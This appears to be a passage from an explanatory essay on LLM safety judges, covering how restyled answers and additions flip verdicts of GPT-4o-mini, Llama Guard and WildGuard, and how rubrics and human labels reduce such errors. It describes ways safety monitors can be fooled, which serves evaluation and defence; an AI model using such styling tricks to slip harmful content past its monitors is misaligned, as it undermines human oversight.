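Developers can change a safety judge's instructions, which is an advantage over voters. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with two rubrics. The general one already told the model to judge content rather than tone, but one addition still flipped 19.9% of its verdicts. A shorter rubric, which asked only whether specific and usable harmful content was present, cut this to 1.7%. With that rubric, one of the additions to refusals turned 2.3% of correct verdicts into false alarms, a small increase from 0.4%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly suggest asking whether an answer contains a particular kind of harm instead of which answer is safer, though they didn't test this.

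A written definition also makes a judge's mistakes measurable. If a safety judge passes an answer that meets its definition of harm, people can label the answer, count the mistake and compare judges by how often they make it. A vote for a flattering answer, by contrast, isn't an error. On the original answers in Eiras and colleagues' sample, WildGuard was right 93% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 92% of the time.

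Human labels are still necessary, and sometimes they are enough by themselves. Lee and colleagues compared the precision of estimates from corrected judges with that of estimates from the same number of human labels alone. For seven judges that predicted Arena votes, the labels alone were more precise. By the same calculation, the judge in the example above, which is right about 97% of the time, would also give a slightly less precise estimate than the labels alone if people labelled a random sample. It is more useful for finding suspicious answers among millions than for estimating how common they are.

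Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators restyle the answers they are about to score, run the judge again and publish the flip rate next to the safety score. This costs little, as their whole study used less than $10 of paid model access, but it only covers the changes an evaluator thinks of. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in stories than in ordinary answers, while Llama Guard 4 was weak against two of the nine additions, and neither study tested the other's judge. The steadiest classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, has not been tested on the stories.
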